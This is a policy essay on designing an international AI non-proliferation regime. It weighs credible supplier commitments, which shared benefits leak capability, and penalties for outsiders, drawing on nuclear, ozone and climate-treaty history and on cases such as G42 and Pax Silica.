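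A treaty between governments could go further by setting money aside in advance. When the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis in 1981, they put $1 billion of Iranian assets into an account to pay American claims that an international tribunal approved. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. An AI supplier could deposit money on similar terms, and a tribunal could pay it to members that lost access without good reason. The supplier would then lose money by cutting off a member unfairly, and the member could put the payment towards a replacement. This would not help much if only one developer remained, because the member would have no other supplier to buy from.

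An advantage of mutual dependence is that it needs no court or new technology. Brookings sees American reliance on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers as a reason for all sides to show restraint. It advises against using their products to apply pressure, partly because that would invite a confrontation. The United States can also restrict its suppliers, since its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

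The leader can also act faster than its suppliers can retaliate. The June directive cut off the newest models on the day it arrived. If the Netherlands had stopped shipping lithography machines in response, the effect on chip factories would have taken months or years to appear, and every AI chip already in use would have kept working. The suppliers' leverage did not prevent the June order, although they might have used it if the cut-off had lasted. That leverage protects them best against a long cut-off, which would hurt them most but would also give them time to do real damage in return. Countries such as Kenya and Peru have no comparable product to withhold.

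A member without such a product could still bargain over the order in which the two sides act. The supplier might first deliver a local copy and the computing power to run it, and the member would then let inspectors seal its training cluster. The member would dismantle the cluster years later, if the supplier had kept its promises. If the sealed cluster let the member return to the frontier in two years instead of four, the supplier's loss from betrayal in the invented example would rise from 8.2 to 12.8, and the supplier would again do better to keep its word. But making the promise credible in this way would leave several states within two years of the frontier, and the regime is meant to reduce that number.

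## Whether shared benefits spread the capability they are meant to contain

Keeping a member close to the frontier makes promises to it more credible, but it also leaves the member better able to break its own promise. Many of the benefits on offer, including chips, models and training, can help a country build what it has agreed not to build. Nuclear suppliers have had this problem since the 1950s, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed them to go on sharing anyway. Political scientists have tried to measure how far the suppliers' help spread nuclear weapons, but they disagree, partly because they count different kinds of help.

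### Four studies of nuclear assistance

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete it, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof", because trained people and equipment make a bomb cheaper, so a government that had no plans for one may be tempted later, in a crisis.

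Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studies a narrower and more obviously dangerous group of transfers: bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. It finds that these transfers were an important cause of proliferation. Countries that were better able to make weapons were more likely to do so, whether the ability came from abroad or from their own industry.

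Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) linked proliferation to the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid with the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it after use. The agency also helps countries with cancer treatment and farming, so this result is a reason to restrict fuel-cycle aid more than to end all aid.

The main reply is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which compares countries with and without a nuclear energy programme. A country counts as having a programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction.

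| | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann. If those rates held for 30 years, about 14 percent of countries with an energy programme would start a weapons programme, compared with 6 percent of the others. But the higher rate comes from only about four cases. One is Iran, which began its weapons programme while the war with Iraq had halted work on its power reactor. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

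Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for this, Miller finds that an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance in these data. Basic industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, energy programmes are associated with lower odds. Miller concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that the tests could miss a real effect, so the study is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

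### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann counts agreements, while Miller counts power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never began building a power reactor, and Miller leaves out research reactors. Both could be right, since training and research equipment might bring a country closer to a bomb, while a full power industry also gives it something to lose.

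Alternatively, countries already seeking weapons may have asked for more help. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb and sign four cooperation agreements each, while the other 90 sign one each. If five of the 10 then start weapons programmes, those five will have signed four agreements each and the other 95 an average of about 1.2. A researcher would find a strong link between help and weapons programmes even if the help had made no difference.

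In some countries, interest in weapons came before the energy programme. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began work on power reactors after they had started to pursue weapons. Miller measures energy programmes a year before the decision to pursue weapons, so later reactors don't count as a cause, but a government may have wanted a bomb for much longer than a year before that decision. Suppliers' caution can bias the results the other way. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. If suppliers refuse the most suspicious customers, the help that does go ahead will look safer than it would be if anyone could buy it.

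Hymans (2011) argues that civilian help may often hamper the growth of developing countries' capacity to make weapons. Miller accepts that the capability grows but argues that two political effects offset it. An energy programme gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors, scientists and purchases to watch, which fits the lower rate of underestimates in the table for countries with such programmes. The agencies also overestimated these countries' weapons programmes more often, so the extra attention made them more suspicious but not more accurate.

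The other effect is dependence. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden found that it could not use its reactors for weapons without endangering its supplies from the United States. Miller calls these easy cases for the argument, since both countries were on good terms with the United States and Taiwan also feared losing American protection.

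Dependence restrains a state only while its supplier is willing to use it as leverage and is hard to replace. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests mattered more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that America's ability to use civilian nuclear sales to limit proliferation is declining.

### India's reactor and Urenco's drawings

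Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and used it in a May 1974 nuclear test, which the Indian government called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, gives the test as an example of civilian help contributing to a bomb. A benefit agreement for AI could fail in the same way if it banned "harmful" training without defining the word or letting anyone check.

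In the other case, Pakistan got enrichment technology without any agreement to help it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, which had him translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge. After India's test, Khan offered to help Pakistan's government, and at the end of 1975 he went home with centrifuge designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons. Khan's network later sold enrichment components to Iran and Libya, and Kroenig argued at a Wilson Center event that it did so with the Pakistani government's acquiescence.

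Urenco resembles a joint AGI project more closely than a reactor sale does, because several governments set it up and it had staff from many countries and a chain of subcontractors. Khan took only information, so inspectors who weighed Urenco's uranium would have found nothing missing.

Suppliers concluded that they should sell reactors and fuel but keep enrichment and reprocessing to themselves, though they have never fully agreed on this. President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that the main suppliers stop selling both technologies to countries that did not already have them, but the proposal failed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration then tried to put similar conditions into some of its agreements. An AI regime would also have to decide which part of the technology to hold back, and the answer differs for each benefit it might offer.

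### Chips

A chip that can run a model can usually also help train one. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in 29 days. They would need 79 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in Forethought's draft treaty, although 100,000 chips could do it in about 290 days. A gift of 1,000 chips for hospitals and universities would therefore be fairly safe under the higher limit but need close supervision under the lower one. Better algorithms would reduce the safety margin in both cases.

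Engineers have proposed several safeguards that stay with the chip after delivery:

- A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known server. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This helps to catch smuggling but shows nothing about what the chip is doing. The cost to the recipient is small, mainly that it has to keep the chips in contact with the outside world.
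- The manufacturer can limit fast connections to small groups of chips. Training a large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips, while running one takes far fewer. The recipient would lose some legitimate scientific computing. The limit also gets weaker as developers learn to train across loosely connected sites, and much of modern training consists of a model attempting problems, which small groups of chips can do.
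- A chip can stop working unless the supplier renews its licence. This would give the regime a strong response to cheating, but the recipient would have to trust a foreign government with a switch that could also turn off its banks. A hacker who got hold of the licensing system could do the same.

Offering chips subject to inspection might still be safer than offering nothing. Miller's evidence on detection suggests that a civilian programme can make a secret one easier to find. Inspectors who visited a member's data centres would learn who its engineers were and how much power the centres used. A country that relied on smuggled chips would reveal much less.

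### Access through a server

A supplier that provides access to a model over the internet can withdraw it at any time, but the answers the model has already given can still help a competitor. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have used this method to stay close to American ones.

Distillation is a particular problem for a regime that limits training compute. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can reach a given ability with less compute than it would otherwise need. A member could therefore stay below the limit and still build a more capable model than the drafters intended. The regime could ban training on frontier models' answers, but it would then have to verify where a member's training data came from as well as how many chips it used.

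Suppliers can guard against copying by checking customers' identities, limiting the number of questions, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns. These measures work less well against a government. If 50,000 officials each asked 20 questions a day, the supplier would send a million answers a day, and a state laboratory could mix its own questions in with theirs. To find them, the supplier would have to read much of the government's traffic. A tax office might accept that, but a defence ministry probably would not, and any encryption that stopped the supplier from reading the traffic would also hide the copying.

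Some countries could make little use of stolen answers, because distillation still needs a reasonably good starting model, a sizeable cluster and engineers who know how to train models on it. The same million answers would be far more useful to a laboratory in Beijing or Paris than to a ministry in a country with no AI developer.

### Model weights

A supplier cannot recall unprotected weights. The recipient can use them as a starting point for a better model without having paid for the most expensive part of development.

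The supplier can encrypt the weights and deliver them to a sealed facility whose approved chips decrypt them only while running the model. It can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 2.8 terabytes. If the facility's outgoing connections carried only 1 megabyte a second in total, sending out the weights would take at least 32 days. The same connections could deliver text to about 5,000 people at once, but not much video. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the facility would also need guards and inspectors.

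The recipient would lose much of what it wanted from a local copy. It could not adapt the model to its own languages without permission, examine it for hidden weaknesses or move it to another building. Foreign inspectors would have a reason to visit a site that might also handle military secrets. The supplier could avoid some of these restrictions by providing an older model, which would be less dangerous if it leaked but also less useful.

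### Staff exchanges

People who learn training methods can take that knowledge home, and no technical device can erase it. A method that saves a developer months of failed experiments may take only a few pages to write down. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists under a civilian nuclear programme, and the United States did the same for South Africans. Fuhrmann notes that the North Korean and South African weapons programmes later benefited.

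A project can separate its teams so that visitors learn to test models or apply them to medicine but never see how the main training runs work. It can also vet visitors and require them to wait before joining a frontier developer at home. But these rules deny visitors the experience that ambitious countries value most, and some good researchers would refuse the job. Exchanges on safety testing seem the easiest to defend, because a member needs that knowledge to check the regime's claims. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, though, so sharing them still carries some risk.

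Stafford and Trager model a bargain that is designed to let knowledge leak, so that the other side can return to the race if the leader cheats. A regime that withheld all such knowledge would leak less but would need another way to reassure its members.

### Whether membership removes the motive

Forethought argues that a multinational AGI project could limit the spread of the technology. Intelsat gave its members all of its technical information, but this project could share much less. Each founder might hold only an encrypted piece of the weights. The project could restrict membership, demand strong security from the companies it hired, and require members to prevent frontier development on their territory unless it was equally secure. Governments could help protect the developers they hosted. Forethought also argues that countries inside the project would have less reason to build frontier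 AI themselves.

The security measures are sensible, but each additional country adds staff, officials and suppliers who might leak something. Only three countries took part in Urenco. The argument about motives has some support from Taiwan and Sweden, where dependence on civilian supplies helped to discourage weapons programmes, but less from Intelsat, because some of its members built their own satellites.

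A state's motives can also change after it has received the knowledge. The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, when the two were allies, including a research reactor and its fuel. Between 1988 and 1992, under a very different government, Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from material irradiated in that reactor. Membership might well have removed the shah's reasons to build alone, but the later government would still have had the reactor.

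Forethought adds that some spread of the technology might be good, because it would keep power from concentrating in one project. This is a serious argument for sharing, but it does little to reassure someone who supports consolidation because each additional developer adds to the danger.

### Benefits that leak little

The safest valuable benefits to share are things AI has already produced, such as a new drug, a better crop or a software repair, because they do not contain the model that helped make them. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals promising and low-risk enough to fund immediately. Software repairs need some care because attackers can study a fix to find the original flaw. The supplier would therefore have to help members install fixes quickly, but it would not have to give them a model that can write attacks.

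Giving states money, votes or security assurances also reveals little about how to build AI. A state could spend the money on a secret programme, so payments are safer if the regime also controls large purchases of chips. Members need some technical information to vote on safety policy, but they could judge test results without seeing the training methods. For countries that mainly want a reliable service, monitored access through a server probably offers the best balance between benefit and containment. Guaranteeing price and capacity would make that access more valuable without revealing anything new.

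Unrestricted weights and large clusters are the hardest offers to justify, followed by exchanges that teach people to train frontier models. All three would be most useful to countries that are already almost able to build a frontier model, which are also the countries most likely to misuse them. A regime would take little risk in offering Kenya subsidised access and a small inspected cluster. Japan or the Netherlands could make more use of anything that leaked, so the regime would do better to offer them guaranteed supply and a larger say in its decisions.

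## Whether offers work without penalties for outsiders

Some states may stay out even when offered guaranteed supply and a larger vote. The regime can then improve its offer or penalize refusal. If a state fully trusts the regime's promises, an extra 15 of benefits and a penalty of 15 for staying out have the same effect on its choice. Either would make the ambitious rival in the earlier example just willing to join. But if 100 members all receive the same benefits, raising them by 15 to attract one more state means providing an extra 1,515 across all 101 members. A penalty requires only the resources to make the threat believable and to carry it out against states that still refuse.

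### Non-members in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They would ban superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to make it safe, and they do not rely on benefits alone to persuade states to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which left the treaty. An agreement on superintelligence could not succeed if even one country built it outside the agreement.

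Under MIRI's proposal, members could keep using current AI and run large chip clusters under supervision. They would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and poorer members would get technical support and help with the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it. MIRI expects the founders, including the United States and China, to do much of this early work.

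Outsiders would face increasingly severe measures:

- Members would stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would ban imports of AI services developed there.
- If a state with many advanced chips still refused to join, members could restrict other trade, impose sanctions and deny visas.
- If there was credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

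MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, presents the agreement partly as a way to avoid war, because it gives frightened governments other options to try first. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but an outsider would not have made that promise, so an attack on its territory could still start a war.

The terms for ordinary members are hard. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, and together could amend the agreement for everyone. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Joining would therefore be almost irreversible for a country like Japan. Scher and colleagues think nearly all states would accept these terms once they understood the danger, given American and Chinese influence.

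The coalition's influence over outside states depends on both the United States and China taking part. MIRI argues that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included China, the United States and close US allies. If China stayed out, it could sell its own chips to other outsiders, which would make the main penalty, a cutoff from the coalition's chips, much weaker.

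### A coalition without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a December 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, sets out a plan that would begin without either superpower. It is meant for countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. Such countries can ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". They would also have to hope that the superpower could control the AI it had built.

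The plan proposes a binding agreement that would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and at least 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Nobody would have to impose penalties before the agreement took effect, so early signatories would not provoke a superpower while they were weak.

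After that, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and then with targeted sanctions, an embargo and complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see joining as a way to isolate the other, and that the last outsiders would then give in.

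A superpower could break up this coalition by dealing with its members separately. In 2024 about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States. Washington could therefore threaten Canada with far greater losses than the rest of the coalition could, or offer it a tariff exemption for leaving. Each departure would reduce the coalition's share of world trade and weaken the pressure on everyone else. The plan's drafters accept that their first version did not address this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but rely mainly on members' conviction. They think a government that expects even a successful superintelligence to end its country's independence would be hard to buy off.

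The reply is reasonable for a government that holds this belief, but governments change, and few leaders seem to hold it now. The objection also applies to penalties for defectors, because a coalition that has just lost its largest members has less trade to withhold from them. Leicht, who advises middle powers to buy access, is more dismissive. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the plan with honesty about what such pressure would take, including threats of sabotage against an ally, but sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, partly because defying them would be an easy political win at home.

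Economic pressure may also come too late. The drafters concede that a superpower may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory if it thinks superintelligence is close. The pressure would therefore have to work early, when fewer governments are frightened enough to apply it.

### Who ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The history of nuclear non-proliferation helps test how far benefits, guarantees and threats each led states to join. Way and Sasikumar (2004) considered many possible motives for ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For example, they asked whether a defence pact matters more to a threatened country, and whether the offer of civilian technology appeals most to industrial countries that need energy.

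In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) divides states by how much they would give up by joining. Countries such as Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had little interest in a bomb, and joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. They ratified early and would probably have joined for less. Countries with more to lose needed a separate deal with a superpower, usually a promise of protection, a threat or both. For those with the most to lose, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, no offer that the superpowers would have found worth making was enough. A uniform offer generous enough to attract the last group would have given everyone else more than they needed to join, so in Verdier's model the superpowers do better to leave that group out and punish it.

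Verdier then tests this account against the dates when about 150 countries ratified. The table gives the estimated change in a country's rate of ratification at any given time, with other factors held constant.

| Factor | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| A superpower's formal promise of defence | +71% |
| American aid per person, one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| A long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
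| Income per person, one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above average | −23% |

A country with both a promise of defence and an enemy next door ratified at about the same rate as a country with neither, because the two effects almost exactly cancel out (1.71 × 0.59 is about 1.01). Verdier illustrates the value of protection with Norway, which ruled out nuclear weapons after joining NATO, and neighbouring Sweden, which was outside the alliance and kept a weapons programme until 1972.

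The small estimated effect of aid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the variable covers all American economic and military aid, most of which had nothing to do with the treaty, and the estimate changes sign when the model also includes democracy. The result for guarantees has an exception for which Verdier has no ready explanation. Latin American countries in the Rio Pact, a defence agreement with the United States, ratified the treaty more slowly than others.

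Penalties on outsiders seem to have mattered most when suppliers cooperated. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters agreed to restrict nuclear sales, but the group soon stopped meeting. France, West Germany and others sold nuclear plants that the United States did not want sold. From 1977 to 1991 the ratification rate was half that of other years, and it recovered after the exporters began to cooperate again. However, the Cold War was ending at the same time, and Verdier's data don't show how much each change contributed to the recovery.

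Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the nuclear regime as collusion between Washington and Moscow, in which each restrained its own allies and clients because the other did the same. An ally whose protector refused it a bomb could not simply turn to the other side for help. On this account, MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China is closer to the nuclear precedent than a coalition of middle powers would be. The precedent therefore offers little guidance on how to bring in one of the two colluding powers.

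States sometimes join a treaty and then break it, as Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A low rate of cheating among members might not show that the treaty works, because states with little interest in nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) adjusted for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so the treaty probably restrained some of them.

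### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to every member from 1970, but Italy, Japan and South Korea had not ratified the treaty by early 1974. The American government was not pressing them to, in line with an order President Nixon gave officials in 1969. In January 1972 Nixon told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan could take its time over ratifying and keep potential enemies worried. Henry Kissinger repeated the message in private. Japanese opponents of the treaty later used reports of the conversation to argue that the United States did not want Japan to join.

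India's test changed the policy. According to *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), Canada made uranium sales to Italy conditional on ratification. The United States was less direct with Japan, but in September 1975 Kissinger told Tokyo that ratification would simplify American exports of nuclear materials. Japan had also worried about American plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, because neither country had ratified. Those plans worried Japan much less after Washington demanded inspections of all nuclear sites in both countries. Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in June 1976.

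These cases suggest that civilian benefits attracted hesitant states mainly after suppliers threatened to withhold them. Other things also changed, since Japan was negotiating the terms of its inspections. But its government told parliament that staying out would harm the country's nuclear power industry, which is fairly direct evidence that the threat worked.

O'Mahoney's evidence also helps explain why statistical studies can miss such threats. Fuhrmann's 2009 study found no sign that joining the treaty helped a state get civilian nuclear assistance. But if the states most exposed to a cut-off ratify in time, no supplier has to cut them off, and the threat doesn't show up in trade records.

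Miller makes a similar argument about sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Suppose 20 governments are considering building a nuclear bomb, and 15 of them depend on the United States for trade or protection. If those 15 give up the idea for fear of sanctions and the other five go ahead, the United States will penalise only the five that care least about sanctions. Those sanctions may all fail, even though the threat stopped three-quarters of the possible programmes. Miller finds this pattern in data from 1950 to 2000. After American law made the threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme, but sanctions rarely stopped the programmes that did begin. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have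 done so since.

An argument about threats that nobody carried out is hard to disprove. Fewer countries might have started programmes even without the threats, because those with the strongest motives had already tried. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent states reduces this problem but does not remove it, since dependent states often had an ally's protection as well.

### South Korea and Taiwan

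South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began looking into nuclear weapons around 1970, as American forces were leaving Vietnam. By late 1973 he had a $2 billion plan to develop the capability within a decade. South Korea also wanted to buy a power reactor and a research reactor from Canada.

Canada's cabinet decided in December 1974 to sell South Korea a power reactor only if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and told Seoul so in January 1975. By 26 February, South Korean officials had confidentially informed a Canadian diplomat that President Park would ratify the treaty. South Korea ratified on 23 April. Many scholars have credited American pressure for the decision, because the US Senate took up a resolution in March linking a reactor loan to ratification, but O'Mahoney shows that Canada's pressure came first. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States found it harder than Canada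 to make threats because it had so many other interests in its alliance with Seoul.

South Korea signed in return for the Canadian reactor, but its weapons programme continued until December 1976. The programme ended only after American threats, and it had also made little technical progress. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. Verdier treats this as a typical separate deal for a state that stood to lose a fair amount by joining. The threat and the promise came together, so the case can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

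Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970 but still worked on technology for a bomb. The United States pressed it to stop in 1976 and 1977. As noted earlier, most officials at one meeting during that period thought Taiwan had to give in because Washington controlled its reactor fuel. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan as an example of how a credible threat can stop a programme already under way. The threat works if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Governments that have watched others suffer sanctions are less likely to make that mistake, which may be why later threats stopped so few programmes.

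The American defence treaty with Taiwan ended at the start of 1980. Taiwan resumed work on a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been passing information to the CIA left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close its research reactor. So the threat still worked without a formal alliance, though Taiwan continued to rely on American weapons and hoped for American help in a war.

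Aid and technology did more to persuade these two governments to sign than to make them stop. Both had already promised not to make a bomb when Washington, which they depended on for fuel and protection, forced them to end their programmes. Few states depend on the United States that heavily for AI today, but assured access could create a similar dependence. States would benefit from the access when they joined, and the United States could later use it to put pressure on them.

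The United States could not stop every country from building nuclear weapons, and it sometimes settled for keeping them out of sight. Bell and colleagues (2023) count deals to hide the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals among the successes of American policy. An AI regime meant to prevent even a single accident could not make that compromise, because a hidden frontier project would be as dangerous as a public one.

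### The ozone treaty and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It combines a fund for poorer members with a ban on trade with non-members. The ban was in the original treaty. From 1990 members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer export CFCs to them. Members later stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that obeyed the limits without joining could apply for an exemption, much as Forethought would let non-members in good standing keep trading in AI.

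China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first, although they knew about the ban. Both expected to need millions of refrigerators, and neither had caused much of the damage to the ozone layer. In June 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, about six months before the export ban took effect.

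The order of events suggests that the ban was not enough to persuade these two countries, at least before it took effect, but it does not show that the fund would have been enough without the ban. South Korea is a partial comparison. It joined in February 1992 and did not draw on the fund, but it exported refrigerators and electronics and had good reason to fear losing its customers. A large country with a growing home market could resist trade pressure for longer and so hold out for money.

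The extra $80 million came to about 4 cents for each person in China and India. An offer that small could help because manufacturers had developed substitutes, and a refrigerator works about as well without CFCs. No comparable substitute exists for a frontier model. The rich countries had also agreed to give up CFCs roughly a decade before poorer members had to. A consolidation regime would ask outside states to stop building frontier models while its own project continued, and neither a fund nor a trade ban would change that.

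*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, examines how large a penalty has to be to get countries to join. In its model of 15 regions, club members agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. With no tariff, hardly any regions join. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent brings in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff has to be about 5 percent, and at $100, even a tariff of 10 percent, the highest in the study, does not secure full participation.

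The tariff can be so low because joining costs a country little. A country whose exports to the club equal 20 percent of its economy would lose at most about 0.4 percent of its income to a 2 percent tariff (0.2 × 0.02). If a government expected its own AI programme to add 5 percent to the country's income, the tariff would have to be 25 percent to offset that. A state with no realistic programme might give up almost nothing by joining, so a small penalty could be enough.

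Nordhaus's penalty is also a more credible threat than a ban on chip sales. A small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. A company that stops selling chips loses revenue and complains to its government. Nordhaus's model also leaves out retaliation, and he would change trade law to forbid it. A legal ban might restrain a country worried about its exports, but probably not one that thought its security was at stake.

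### G42 and Pax Silica

The Emirati AI company G42 had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to some countries in the Middle East, and members of Congress later called for an investigation of G42's ties to China. In December 2023 the company's chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments.

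G42 gave up suppliers and investments that it could replace in return for American money, cloud services and a better chance of getting chips. The offer worked together with a threat the company could already see. The US government did not approve direct sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 until November 2025, about two years after the company started removing its Chinese equipment. Nobody asked G42 to stop developing AI, and it continued to work on its own models, including the Arabic model Jais.

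The states that signed the Pax Silica declaration gave up even less that anyone can identify. In Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, counts 15 signatories by June 2026. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, and Taiwan endorsed the principles under a separate arrangement. Fedasiuk mainly describes what members contribute:

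- Qatar provides capital, and Norway can invest through its sovereign wealth fund.
- Israel provides engineers and the site of a planned semiconductor plant, under a 99-year lease.
- The Philippines assembles components.

Fedasiuk, who supports the project, sees it as an advantage that a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models will find it expensive to switch for decades. Members therefore give up some of their future freedom to buy from China. They may also give up some freedom to join a rival group if Washington ever sends the letter against "duplicative initiatives". Fedasiuk also warns that treating partners as vassals would provoke a backlash.

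The Pax Silica declaration covers supply chains and does not require signatories to limit training. South Korea signed it while paying domestic companies to develop national models. G42 and the Pax Silica states changed suppliers or promised closer cooperation, but none of them had a frontier programme level with the leaders' to give up.

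## Whether a rival great power would join

Unlike G42 and the Pax Silica states, China has a frontier programme to give up. It also has a large home market, its own chipmakers and nuclear weapons, so penalties that might persuade a smaller state would probably have less effect on China. Three times during the Cold War, a great power had to decide whether to join a regime that others had designed.

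### Two refusals and one accession

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments for violators.

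The order of the obligations favoured the United States. Other countries would have had to admit inspectors and hand over control of their uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working, but the plan set no date for this. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A convention would ban atomic weapons, and countries would destroy any they had within three months, before a control system was in place, so the United States would have had to take the risk first.

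In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

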